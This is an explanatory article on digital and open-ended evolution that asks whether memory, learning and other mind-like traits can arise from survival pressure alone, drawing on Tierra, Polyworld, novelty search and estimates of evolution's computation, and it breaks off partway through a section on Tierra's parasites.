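# Open-ended evolution in digital environments, and whether mind-like traits can emerge from survival pressure alone

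## What digital evolution is, and what "survival pressure alone" means

Digital evolution is evolution inside a computer. Programs or simulated creatures multiply with occasional copying errors, and some leave more copies than others. Engineers use it to breed designs, such as a walking gait for a robot. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems to study them, use it to watch evolution where they can record every birth. The first experiments date from the 1950s, as Taylor, Bedau and colleagues note in *Open-Ended Evolution*, their report on a 2015 workshop in York.

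In some of these systems, nobody specifies what the organisms should be good at. The organisms either persist and multiply or disappear. The question here is whether memory, learning, communication or problem-solving can arise in such systems without anyone rewarding them. Answering it requires a strict definition of "without anyone rewarding them", because an experimenter who sets no goal still designs the rest of the system.

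### The three conditions for evolution

Natural selection does not depend on DNA or any particular chemistry. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) lists three requirements: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and the reproductive success of parents correlates with that of their offspring. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) describes this as perhaps the most cited summary and proposes two new formulations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses a shorter list from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: replication, variation and competition. Dennett lists replication itself rather than the result Lewontin requires of it, which is that offspring resemble their parents in whatever made the parents succeed.

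Copying is easy on a computer, and designers arrange it in several ways. Usually the simulator duplicates a data structure, the genome, whenever its rules call for a birth. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, each organism is a program whose own instructions write a second copy of it into memory. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) starts from random 32-byte programs and provides no copying, so a program that can copy itself has to arise by chance.

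Variation comes from random changes deliberately built into the simulation. In Cicala and colleagues' system, each program has a 1 in 64 chance per round of having one byte replaced at random. Where the genome is a list of numbers, such as the connection strengths of a small neural network, the simulator adds a little random noise to each number. The changes have to be small. If every birth scrambled the whole genome, the offspring of a successful parent would do no better than a random newcomer, so Lewontin's correlation would vanish and the population would drift.

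That leaves differential success, which systems produce in one of two ways. Either someone ranks the organisms and decides which ones to copy, or the organisms run short of something they need.

### Selection by score and selection by shortage

Lehman and colleagues compare the ranking method to horse breeding. The experimenter writes a fitness function, a formula that scores every individual, and the program copies the highest scorers. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before falling over. The alternative has no formula or target. Organisms compete for processor time, storage space for their genomes, or simulated food, and those that get enough leave descendants.

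A small invented example shows how far apart the two can pull. Food pellets appear at random on a grid. Each creature has one gene, which sets how often it takes a step. A pellet gives 50 units of energy, staying alive costs 1 unit per tick of the clock, and a step costs 1 more. Roamers step at every tick and Sitters at one tick in five. Suppose that over 1,000 ticks they fare like this:

| | Roamer | Sitter |
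| --- | --- | --- |
| Pellets eaten | 45 | 35 |
| Energy gained | 2,250 | 1,750 |
| Energy spent | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Energy saved | 250 | 550 |

The same simulation can instead be run with a fitness function. The experimenter wants good foragers, so the score is the number of pellets eaten. Every 1,000 ticks, the program ranks the creatures, copies the top fifth with small changes to the gene, and deletes the rest. Roamers win by 45 to 35, and after enough generations almost every creature is a Roamer. Their wastefulness doesn't lower their score, because only pellets eaten count.

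In the same world without the ranking, a creature disappears when its energy reaches zero, and one that has saved 100 units uses them to make a copy of itself. A Sitter can now make five copies in the time a Roamer makes two, so Sitters take over, although nobody set sitting as a goal. The pressure also changes after that, without anyone changing a rule. If crowding cuts every creature's catch by a third, a Roamer loses 500 units over the next 1,000 ticks and a Sitter loses about 33. The population then shrinks until food is plentiful again.

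The ranked run would have favoured Sitters too if the experimenter had scored energy saved instead of pellets eaten. But the experimenter would have had to know beforehand to count energy saved, and would have had to build the effects of crowding into the score.

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, call adaptation towards an explicitly specified goal extrinsic, and adaptation without one intrinsic. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, argues that freely evolving creatures will find ways of exploiting each other, with "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". He also holds that unless organisms copy themselves, the simulator must also fix the mechanism of selection in advance. This looks too strong, because in Bedau and Packard's model the simulator does the copying but nobody ranks the organisms.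 Ray could fairly answer that the amount of food a creature needs before it reproduces is a criterion the designer wrote. The same objection applies to the 100 units in the invented example.

### Three levels of experimenter involvement

Many of the best-known results come from the wide range of experiments between no goal at all and a full ranking. We can sort experiments into three levels.

Under **survival pressure alone**, selection depends only on how well individuals persist and get copied, with no score or reward for completing tasks. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) describes one such algorithm, medea. Robots drive around an arena, each steered by its genome, and constantly broadcast a copy of that genome over a short distance. When a robot's fixed lifetime ends, it picks at random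 one of the genomes it has received, mutates it and starts again. Nobody compares the robots, so an observer can identify the successful genomes only afterwards, by counting their offspring.

With **rewarded tasks**, the experimenter chooses a task and gives organisms that complete it more resources or more chances to reproduce. Haasdijk and colleagues turned medea into such a system, called monee, and tested it on 100 simulated robots. A robot gets a credit for each coloured puck it drives over, and a robot due for a new genome favours the received genomes with the most credits. This is close to ranking, but a robot that collects many pucks and meets no other robots still leaves no offspring. In Cicala and colleagues' system, the reward is less directly tied to reproduction. A program that correctly evaluates a given polynomial is certain to interact with another program in that round, before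 any deduction for slow running, while a program that fails has a 0.3 chance. Solving the polynomial doesn't copy the program, which still needs its own means of copying itself. Avida, a widely used research platform, gives programs extra processor time for completing tasks.

In **selection on a score**, a fitness function decides directly who gets copied, as in the ranked run with the Roamers.

Food seems to blur the border between survival pressure and reward, because the designer supplies both. A rough test is to delete the code that recognises the task and see what remains. Without its credits, monee is the same as medea, and the robots still spread their genomes. When Cicala and colleagues removed the link between the polynomial and the chance to interact, self-copying programs still took over and still moved to a more compact way of copying, though more slowly. But if the food is removed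 from the grid of Roamers and Sitters, everything dies. Food there is part of the physics, and the program never checks how a creature got it.

A paper's own label for its system can be misleading. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) presents a platform for evolution with no fitness function, and no single number ranks the agents. But the program picks survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction, three criteria that the designer chose. It also reintroduces archived genomes when novelty falls too low. On a strict reading, this is selection on a three-part score, with added intervention to maintain novelty. Evolutionary activity lasted in 7 of 12 runs, and in each of those the measured complexity of the agents levelled off. These results are informative about what such a design can sustain, but they aren't evidence about survival pressure alone.

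### What the designer still decides

Only experiments that use survival pressure alone strictly test the title question. If an experimenter rewards a task and organisms evolve to do it, the result shows that mutation and selection can build the ability when it is rewarded. This is useful to know, especially if the run also reveals which simpler traits came first, but it doesn't show whether the ability would help an organism leave more descendants without the reward. Selecting organisms by a score has the same limitation, and they may also evolve to raise the score in ways the experimenter never intended.

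Even when there is no score or rewarded task, the designer fixes the physics, the sensors and the possible actions. Medea has no objective, but Haasdijk and colleagues point out that its genomes spread only when robots come close to one another, so a genome that keeps its robot moving spreads much faster than one that leaves it standing still. The short broadcast range favours movement about as reliably as a reward for movement would. Ray similarly observes that Tierra's instruction set and operating system together determine which relationships between organisms, such as parasitism, are possible.

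The simulated bugs in Bedau and Packard's paper show how tight these limits can be. They live on a grid of 128 by 128 cells and eat food that appears in heaps. Each bug uses up 10 units of food per time step, plus 10 more for each unit of distance it moves. It can distinguish four levels of food in each of five cells, its own and the four adjacent ones, which gives 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sensory states. Its genome is essentially a table that assigns each state one of 256 moves (sixteen distances in sixteen directions). There are 256 to the power 1,024 possible tables, far more than evolution could ever try, but in all of them the bug's move depends only on what it senses now. Internal memory cannot evolve in this world, however useful it would be, because a bug has nowhere to store what it sensed a step ago.

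A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than a negative one. If memory appears in a world without rewards, it can arise without them, at least given those sensors and that physics. If it fails to appear, selection may not have favoured it, or the designer may have built a world where it could not evolve.

### Open-ended evolution

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour without settling into a final state. Most researchers would accept something like this as a starting point, but they disagree about the details. Some definitions also require that the most complex organisms keep getting more complex. Some researchers worry that endless novelty is too easy to produce. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an environment that favours longer strings of bits, where new adaptive traits keep arriving forever but each is just another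 longer string. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, therefore ask for "interesting" new kinds of entity. They concede that the word is vague and subjective, and report that they could not agree on the best way to categorise open-ended evolution.

Counting new kinds of thing is also difficult in practice, because a researcher normally has to say beforehand what to count. *TerraLingua* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to this, since open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions no one can fully anticipate. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also points out that a few measures make sense only in one system, Avida.

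The machine-learning paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition of open-endedness. It considers an observer who watches a system's products arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones, and it calls the system open-ended if the products are both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products is ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if the expected error always falls as the observer sees more products, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. A television showing random static is not novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching the television to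 unrelated channels, it is not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel, learnable things without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information an agent needs about its environment to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. This definition is reasonable for a learning agent but hard to apply to a world without rewards.

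Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, see considerable agreement among artificial-life researchers on what open-ended evolution looks like from outside, but less on what produces it. Many suspect that scoring against an externally defined objective function is the obstacle. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025), for example, attributes evolutionary computing's failure to match nature's inventiveness to such functions. Removing the score is evidently not enough, since many artificial-life models have none, and Packard and colleagues judged in 2019 that artificial-life models still could not match the open-endedness of the living world.

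Open-ended evolution and mind-like traits can also occur separately. The ever-longer strings of bits never stop changing but have nothing resembling a mind, while a population could evolve a useful memory and then permanently stop changing.

### Mind-like traits

A mind-like trait is a measurable ability of a kind people associate with minds. What makes the term usable is that each such ability comes with a test:

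- An organism has memory if its response to the same present input depends on what happened to it earlier. Wiping its internal state should then change what it does.
- It learns if it improves during its own lifetime at something that varies from one lifetime to the next, so that it cannot have inherited the answer.
- Its behaviour is context-dependent if it responds to the same signal differently in different circumstances.
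- Two organisms communicate if a signal from one changes what the other does, and blocking the signal removes the effect.
- Problem-solving in new situations requires success in conditions that none of the organism's ancestors met.

Bedau and Packard's bugs can pass the test for context-dependent behaviour, since a bug may react to food on its left differently depending on whether there is also food ahead. They fail the test for memory because they have no internal state to wipe. The significance of a pass depends on which test it was and how hard it was, and some tests are easy. A program with a single stored bit can count as having memory, but this doesn't show that it can solve problems in general.

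These tests record what organisms do and what happens when an experimenter interferes with them. They provide no evidence about whether the organisms are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be one, and no experiment in this field measures experience.

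## Theoretical arguments for and against minds arising from selection

Much of the confidence that survival pressure alone can produce minds comes from arguments rather than experiments. The oldest argument is that it has already done so on Earth.

### Biology as an existence proof

No one scored the ancestors of crows and humans or paid them for completing tasks, yet their descendants remember, learn and solve problems. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight, since birds, bats and insects were flying long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the version that concerns evolution inside computers roughly as follows:

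1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant amount of selection on a human timescale.
4. So evolution in computers will before long give comparable results, including human-level intelligence.

The first premise is secure, and it is enough to show that selection without a score can produce minds. The second premise goes further, from "possible" to "reasonably likely", and the fact that we evolved supports it much less than it seems to. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produced human-level intelligence, anyone able to wonder about the odds would live on a planet that had. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

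Whether our existence is any evidence at all depends on an unsettled dispute between two assumptions, which a thought experiment illustrates. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in a reference class, here everyone in the rooms. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the probability of heads back to 1/2.

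If we accept the self-indication assumption, the odds start at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one that intelligence evolves easily rather than with difficulty, and no realistic evidence could overturn them. But the same reasoning makes anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us certain that they live in one, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the assumption. If we accept only the self-sampling assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence favours neither scenario, and we have to look at the details of the evolutionary record.

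Clever animals evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, with no prior training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Observer selection doesn't explain these cases, because we would be here to ask how intelligence evolved even if octopuses and crows weren't clever.

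Shulman and Bostrom note two limits to this argument. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and so might have required extraordinary luck. No living lineage besides humans has reached human-level intelligence, so there could be a barrier between the intelligence of crows and that of people, though humans may have prevented rivals from appearing.

Timing also limits how many hard steps evolution on Earth is likely to have involved. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose average waiting time is longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The economist Robin Hanson compares a planet that completes all its hard steps in time to a person who picks five locks by trial and error within an hour. If we look only at the people who succeed, all the hard locks seem to have taken about equally long, and the time left at the end is about as long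 as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth probably has around a billion habitable years left, which suggests fewer than eight hard steps, with at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Any one of these steps could still have been wildly improbable.

So the existence proof is better evidence for modest abilities than for human-level ones, and it is strongest for organisms that already have neurons. Convergent evolution provides no evidence about the origin of neurons. A digital world skips that step if it gives its agents neural networks from the start, but not if it begins with bare self-copying programs.

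Intelligence looks rarer if we also count the lineages that did not evolve it. *Evolution and Complexity* (Miconi, 2008) quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who noted that intelligence appeared in only one of more than 28 animal phyla, and "doubtfully" in the group that includes octopuses. Mayr set a higher bar for intelligence than Shulman and Bostrom do, but his observation is compatible with theirs. Several independent origins show that selection can produce intelligence from a worm-like ancestor, though the thousands of lineages without it suggest that selection usually favours other traits.

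### Arms races and the cost of brains

Competition might keep raising the demands on behaviour without anyone designing harder tasks, because much of what an organism has to deal with is other organisms, which also evolve. For example, when hosts become resistant, parasites that get past the resistance spread, which favours hosts with better defences. If each round requires more elaborate behaviour than the last, the process has no natural stopping point and could produce minds.

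The weak point is the assumption that only a complex opponent can beat a complex one. Miconi lists the ways experiments with coevolving programs go wrong. Simple opponents often defeat complex ones by exploiting a single weakness. Competitors also get stuck at a mediocre level where neither gains by changing strategy, or cycle indefinitely through the same few simple strategies. Selection acts on immediate advantage, which has no general relation to ability.

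A related argument has the same weakness. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that organisms are fitter when they can cope with more kinds of disturbance, and that this takes a larger repertoire of responses, so selection should increase internal variety. Miconi replies that an organism can often ignore a disturbance instead of countering it. Insects, for example, have no internal temperature control, yet they vastly outnumber birds and mammals, which have it.

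Intelligence also has disadvantages. Shulman and Bostrom mention higher energy consumption and slower maturation, and they point out that in a very deadly environment, organisms have little time to benefit from a capacity to learn. In a digital world where agents die young or computation uses up their energy, a better brain has to help quickly enough to outweigh these disadvantages, and selection will usually favor a reflex that needs little computation and works nearly as well.

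Selection does sometimes favour larger brains. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that the relative size of the neocortex in primates correlates with the size of their social groups, but not with diet or foraging behaviour. He also argued that organs that use so much energy are unlikely to grow large "just because they can". Together, these points suggest that living among other clever animals drove up brain size in primates. Miconi accepts such cases and objects only to treating them as the general rule, which seems right. An arms race can produce minds in particular circumstances, but competition alone does not guarantee that those circumstances will arise.

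### Passive and driven trends in complexity

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago, but this doesn't by itself show that selection favours complexity, because drift can also raise the maximum. Life began near the lower limit of complexity, where nothing much simpler could survive. If lineages then gain and lose complexity at random, some will become much more complex, while none can fall below the limit. Both the maximum and the average rise, although no step is biased upwards. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea distinguishes such passive trends from driven ones, in which a bias towards higher values applies throughout the group.

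*Evolutionary Trends* illustrates how watching the minimum can help distinguish a driven trend in complexity from a passive one. In a simple driven trend, the minimum rises along with the rest, while in a passive trend it stays near the lower limit. Bacteria still exist and dominate the planet by most measures, so Miconi concludes that the overall trend is passive. Selection can still act everywhere in a passive trend, because lineages may be under strong selection in different directions. Miconi also argues that evolution raises maximum complexity further than chance could under the right conditions, but can stop complexity from growing at all under the wrong ones.

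The test of the minimum is not decisive. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, point out that simple organisms might survive undisturbed in their own niche even while selection favours complexity elsewhere. The researchers had a better method, because they could switch selection off in a simulation. They used Polyworld, where agents steered by small neural networks look for food, fight and mate. In the version they ran, no fitness function decided which agents reproduced.

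The researchers first ran the world normally and recorded every birth and death. They then ran it again from the same starting point in lockstep mode. For each birth in the first run, the simulator forced a birth at the same time step in the second, with two parents picked at random. For each death, it removed a random agent. The second population therefore had the same numbers of births and deaths, and a similar amount of mutation, but an agent's behaviour did not affect whether it left offspring. They ran ten such pairs for 30,000 time steps each, or about 400 generations.

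The complexity of each agent's neural activity was measured over its lifetime as C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ). H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, a measure of how varied its activity is, and each term in the sum is the variation in one neuron that the others don't account for. C is zero for two neurons that fire independently and for two that never change. It is high when activity is varied and the neurons share a lot of information.

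For roughly the first 4,000 steps, neural complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it, because the founding agents could not sustain their numbers and had to improve or die out. Complexity under selection then levelled off. The randomly drifting populations overtook the selected ones by about step 7,000 and stayed significantly ahead from about step 8,000 to the end, with an average of 0.33 against 0.275. Once the selected agents behaved well enough, most changes made things worse, so selection kept their complexity below the level that chance alone would have reached.

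This is the clearest evidence here that selection keeps the simplest sufficient solution, although a harder world might have moved the plateau. Neural complexity rose again in three of the ten selected populations after step 20,000, apparently because a new or improved behaviour had spread. Greater neural complexity also doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. When the researchers selected directly for neural complexity (C), it rose to about 0.9, but the agents spun around in a stereotyped way that would have been little use for survival.

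### The case against objectives

Two well-known arguments hold that if selection without a goal settles for "good enough", setting a goal to correct this makes the outcome worse.

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wrote that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". This claim rests on the view that unless organisms copy themselves, the simulator must fix the mechanism of selection in advance. Ray adds that machine instructions like those in Tierra are capable of universal computation, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Evolving machine code should therefore be able to reach any level of complexity.

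This argument is partly right, because a fixed score cannot favour an ability that neither raises the score nor comes as a by-product of something that does. But "never" is too strong, because a designer who fixes the criterion leaves open how it is met, and evolution can find new ways to meet it. The point about universal computation shows only that a program with a mind could be written in those instructions, not that a path of small, advantageous changes leads there. Creativity also differs from intelligence, since a new kind of parasite is a creative result even if it is simpler than its host.

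Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, the computer scientists who developed an algorithm called novelty search, argue that the stepping stones to a difficult result often don't resemble it, so selecting for resemblance discards them. Their standard example is a simulated robot in a maze. If selection favours robots that end up closest to the exit in a straight line, the population gets stuck in a dead end beside the exit, because the real route first leads away from it. Novelty search instead favours robots that end up somewhere earlier robots did not. In such mazes it can find the exit more reliably than selecting for closeness does, although it doesn't reward robots for reaching the exit.

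This is a good argument against one way of pursuing ambitious goals, but a much weaker argument for survival pressure alone. Novelty search still ranks individuals by how much they differ from what came before, so it is a form of selection on a score. It also depends on the experimenter's choice of what counts as different, and a large enough space contains endless novel behaviours of no interest. A better-designed objective, such as distance along the corridors, would also get the robot to its goal, but a designer who doesn't know the route to a mind cannot write an equivalent objective for reaching one.

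### What a general agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works. If this result carries over to evolution, selection for competent behaviour would produce an internal model of the world as a by-product.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. From any state the agent can eventually get to any other, and the rules don't change. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and a world model is any reasonably accurate estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. It counts as competent if, for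 every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe what such an agent does when given different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ for every transition, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Longer goals require a more accurate model. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and at most about 0.05 when n is 201.

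The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a lever opens a door with some fixed probability. The agent can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or press a blue one and succeed if it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If we repeat the offer with higher and higher thresholds, the agent eventually switches from blue to red. The threshold at which it switches is close to 100 times the door's probability, so we can estimate that probability from the agent's choices.

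Richens and colleagues also prove that the result requires goals of more than one step, because the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes contains no information about these probabilities. In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and shows that somewhat less general agents are enough. Both results show that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

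Richens and colleagues link their argument to natural evolution. An animal that dies if it fails must succeed at unfamiliar tasks on its first attempt. It would then meet their definition of competence and would need a world model, even without special pressure from social life or scarce resources.

The risk of death explains why an animal must get things right the first time, but not why it should meet the theorem's condition of being able to pursue many different long goals. The theorem's agent receives a goal as an input and adapts its behaviour to it. The Sitters, invented for the example in the previous section, leave plenty of descendants with one gene and no goals, and Bedau and Packard's bugs choose every move from a fixed table, so the theorem does not apply to either. An animal that must find water, food, shelter and mates in an order that keeps changing is closer to the theorem's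 agent. The theorem therefore helps only where selection already favours the ability to pursue many goals, and in Polyworld, selection plateaued well short of what the genome allowed.

### How much computation evolution used

Even if selection would eventually produce minds in a computer, it might take impractically long. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems of all animals over a billion years of evolution in a one-year run would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁶.

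The best-known estimate of evolution's total computation comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, might become affordable. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ over the whole period. Cotra gives only 10% weight to the hypothesis that AI would need about this much computation, and another 10% to its needing more. On this view, evolution was wasteful because populations were far larger than the search required and an animal's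 reproductive success was a noisy signal of its abilities.

The main criticism is that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment for the neurons to respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that this could be trivial for a world like the video game Minecraft and enormous for a realistic planet. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the problem, and thought an artificial environment designed to favour reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Nobody knows how simple such an environment could be. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 project, but gave up after about 20 hours of work.

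Ahuja and Schmidt also collected rival estimates. One critic estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ operations. The researcher Ege Erdil took the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun, assumed the most efficient computation physics allows, and got 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that ideal efficiency with the human body's and got an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰, close to Cotra's number. Observer selection also matters here, because if Earth was lucky, 10⁴¹ operations were enough for one success but a typical attempt of that size would fail. Erdil allows for this by adding as many as six orders of magnitude.

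Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's expected date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible, mainly because training methods improved much faster than her report assumed. The report's estimate of the computation performed by evolution hardly affected that date. AI developers have progressed by training models directly, without repeating evolution, so their progress doesn't test whether survival pressure alone would have worked.

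The number still helps in judging failed runs. Cotra put 10⁴¹ almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could afford in 2020, and Polyworld's 400 generations fall far short of it. The failure of such a run to produce human-level reasoning is therefore very weak evidence that selection can't produce it. Limited computing power is a less convincing explanation when a run fails to produce simple memory, because running a worm's nervous system at 10⁴ operations per second takes little computing power. Evolving that nervous system, however, may have taken vastly more computation than running it.

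## Tierra: what programs evolved when nothing but copying counted

Tierra's organisms are short machine-code programs that compete for processor time and memory. There are no neurons, food or landscape. Ray wrote the first program by hand and gave it only what it needed to copy itself. Within a few million executed instructions, its descendants typically included programs that could no longer copy themselves alone and used their neighbours' code to do it.

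### The virtual computer

The programs run on a simulated computer, partly so that they cannot spread to real ones and partly because ordinary machine code breaks too easily. Changing one random bit of a normal program almost certainly stops it from working, so mutation produces almost no working variants for selection to act on. Ray made the code more tolerant of mutation by changing how it handles numbers and addresses.

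Ordinary machine instructions often contain numbers, such as the address to jump to, and each possible number in effect makes a different instruction. Ray's example is Core War, a game in which programs compete for memory. Its language seems to have ten instructions, but has about 10¹¹ when the numbers are included. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. A program that needs the number 4 sets a register (a small store inside the processor) to zero, flips the last bit to get 1, and doubles it twice by shifting the bits left.

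Without numbers, a program can't jump to a specific address, so it searches for a pattern instead. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing except serve as markers, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest place where the complementary pattern, 1110, appears. If the pattern doesn't appear within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails and the program continues. Ray took this idea from molecules in a cell, which bind where their shapes match, without using coordinates.

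The memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Each creature has its own simulated processor and a block of memory that no other creature can write to. It can also obtain a second block in which to build its offspring. But any creature can read and execute another's code, and almost all the ecology in Tierra depends on this.

One queue, the slicer, gives each creature's processor a short turn. Short programs have an advantage if all turns are equally long, because they take fewer steps to copy, but selection favors no particular size if turns are proportional to a creature's size. A second queue, the reaper, removes creatures from the top once the memory is about 80% full. Newborns join at the bottom, so the risk of death generally rises with age. A creature moves up a place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and down a place when it succeeds at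 either of two instructions that are hard to execute properly. Ray thus built in a mild preference for programs that run without errors. But the simulator doesn't score creatures or reward them for any task, so Tierra is a case of survival pressure alone.

Mutations have several sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and it flips a bit in roughly one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions creatures copy. Instructions also occasionally produce the wrong result, so an instruction to add one may add two or nothing. Later in a run, sloppy copying by parasites moves pieces of code between creatures, and this alone is enough to keep evolution going.

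### The 80-instruction ancestor

The first creature is 80 instructions long, and 48 of these are the do-nothing markers. The pattern 1111 marks its beginning and 1110 its end. It reproduces like this:

1. It searches backwards for 1111 and forwards for 1110 to find where it begins and ends.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length and keeps the result in a register.
3. It requests an empty block of that length for its offspring.
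4. It calls its copy procedure, which has the marker 1100. The procedure copies one instruction, moves on to the next, lowers a counter by one, and repeats until the counter reaches zero.
5. It executes the "divide" instruction. The parent can no longer write to the new block, and the offspring gets its own processor and joins both queues.
6. It goes back to step 3.

The ancestor takes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one, because it measures itself only once. Ray originally wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and did not design it to evolve into anything in particular. One ancestor and its descendants fill the soup with about 375 creatures after some 400,000 instructions, and from then on the reaper removes creatures to make room for new ones.

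### Parasites, resistance and hyper-parasites

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third of the four markers at the start of the copy procedure. If it changes from 0 to 1, the pattern 1100 becomes 1110, which marks the end of a creature. The mutant therefore finds an end marker too early, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and copies only those to its offspring.

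The resulting offspring, a parasite, has no copy procedure and cannot reproduce alone. When it calls for one, the search continues into the surrounding memory. If a complete creature is within range, the parasite's processor runs that creature's copy procedure and returns to the parasite's own code once the copy is finished.

The parasite harms its host only by competing with it, which it does well because it has 45 instructions to copy instead of 80. It does not take over completely because, when hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copy procedure within range. Their calls fail, and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

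Parasites can also preserve diversity. Ray switched mutation off and started a soup with 20 sizes of self-copying creature. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Some creatures of 79 instructions resist parasites. Ray placed a parasite between two of them, and the parasite reproduced a little before dying out. When he repeated the test with the ancestor, the parasite and host coexisted indefinitely. Creatures of 79 instructions dominated some freely evolving soups for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

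Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite did invade the resistant host. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing one. Ray tested 14 other genotypes of the same length against this host and none could invade, so length alone does not explain the parasite's success.

Hyper-parasites reproduce by taking over parasites' processors. The one Ray describes has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's, and its method depends on two changes. The parasite's processor arrives at the copy procedure with the parasite's location in one register and its length in another.

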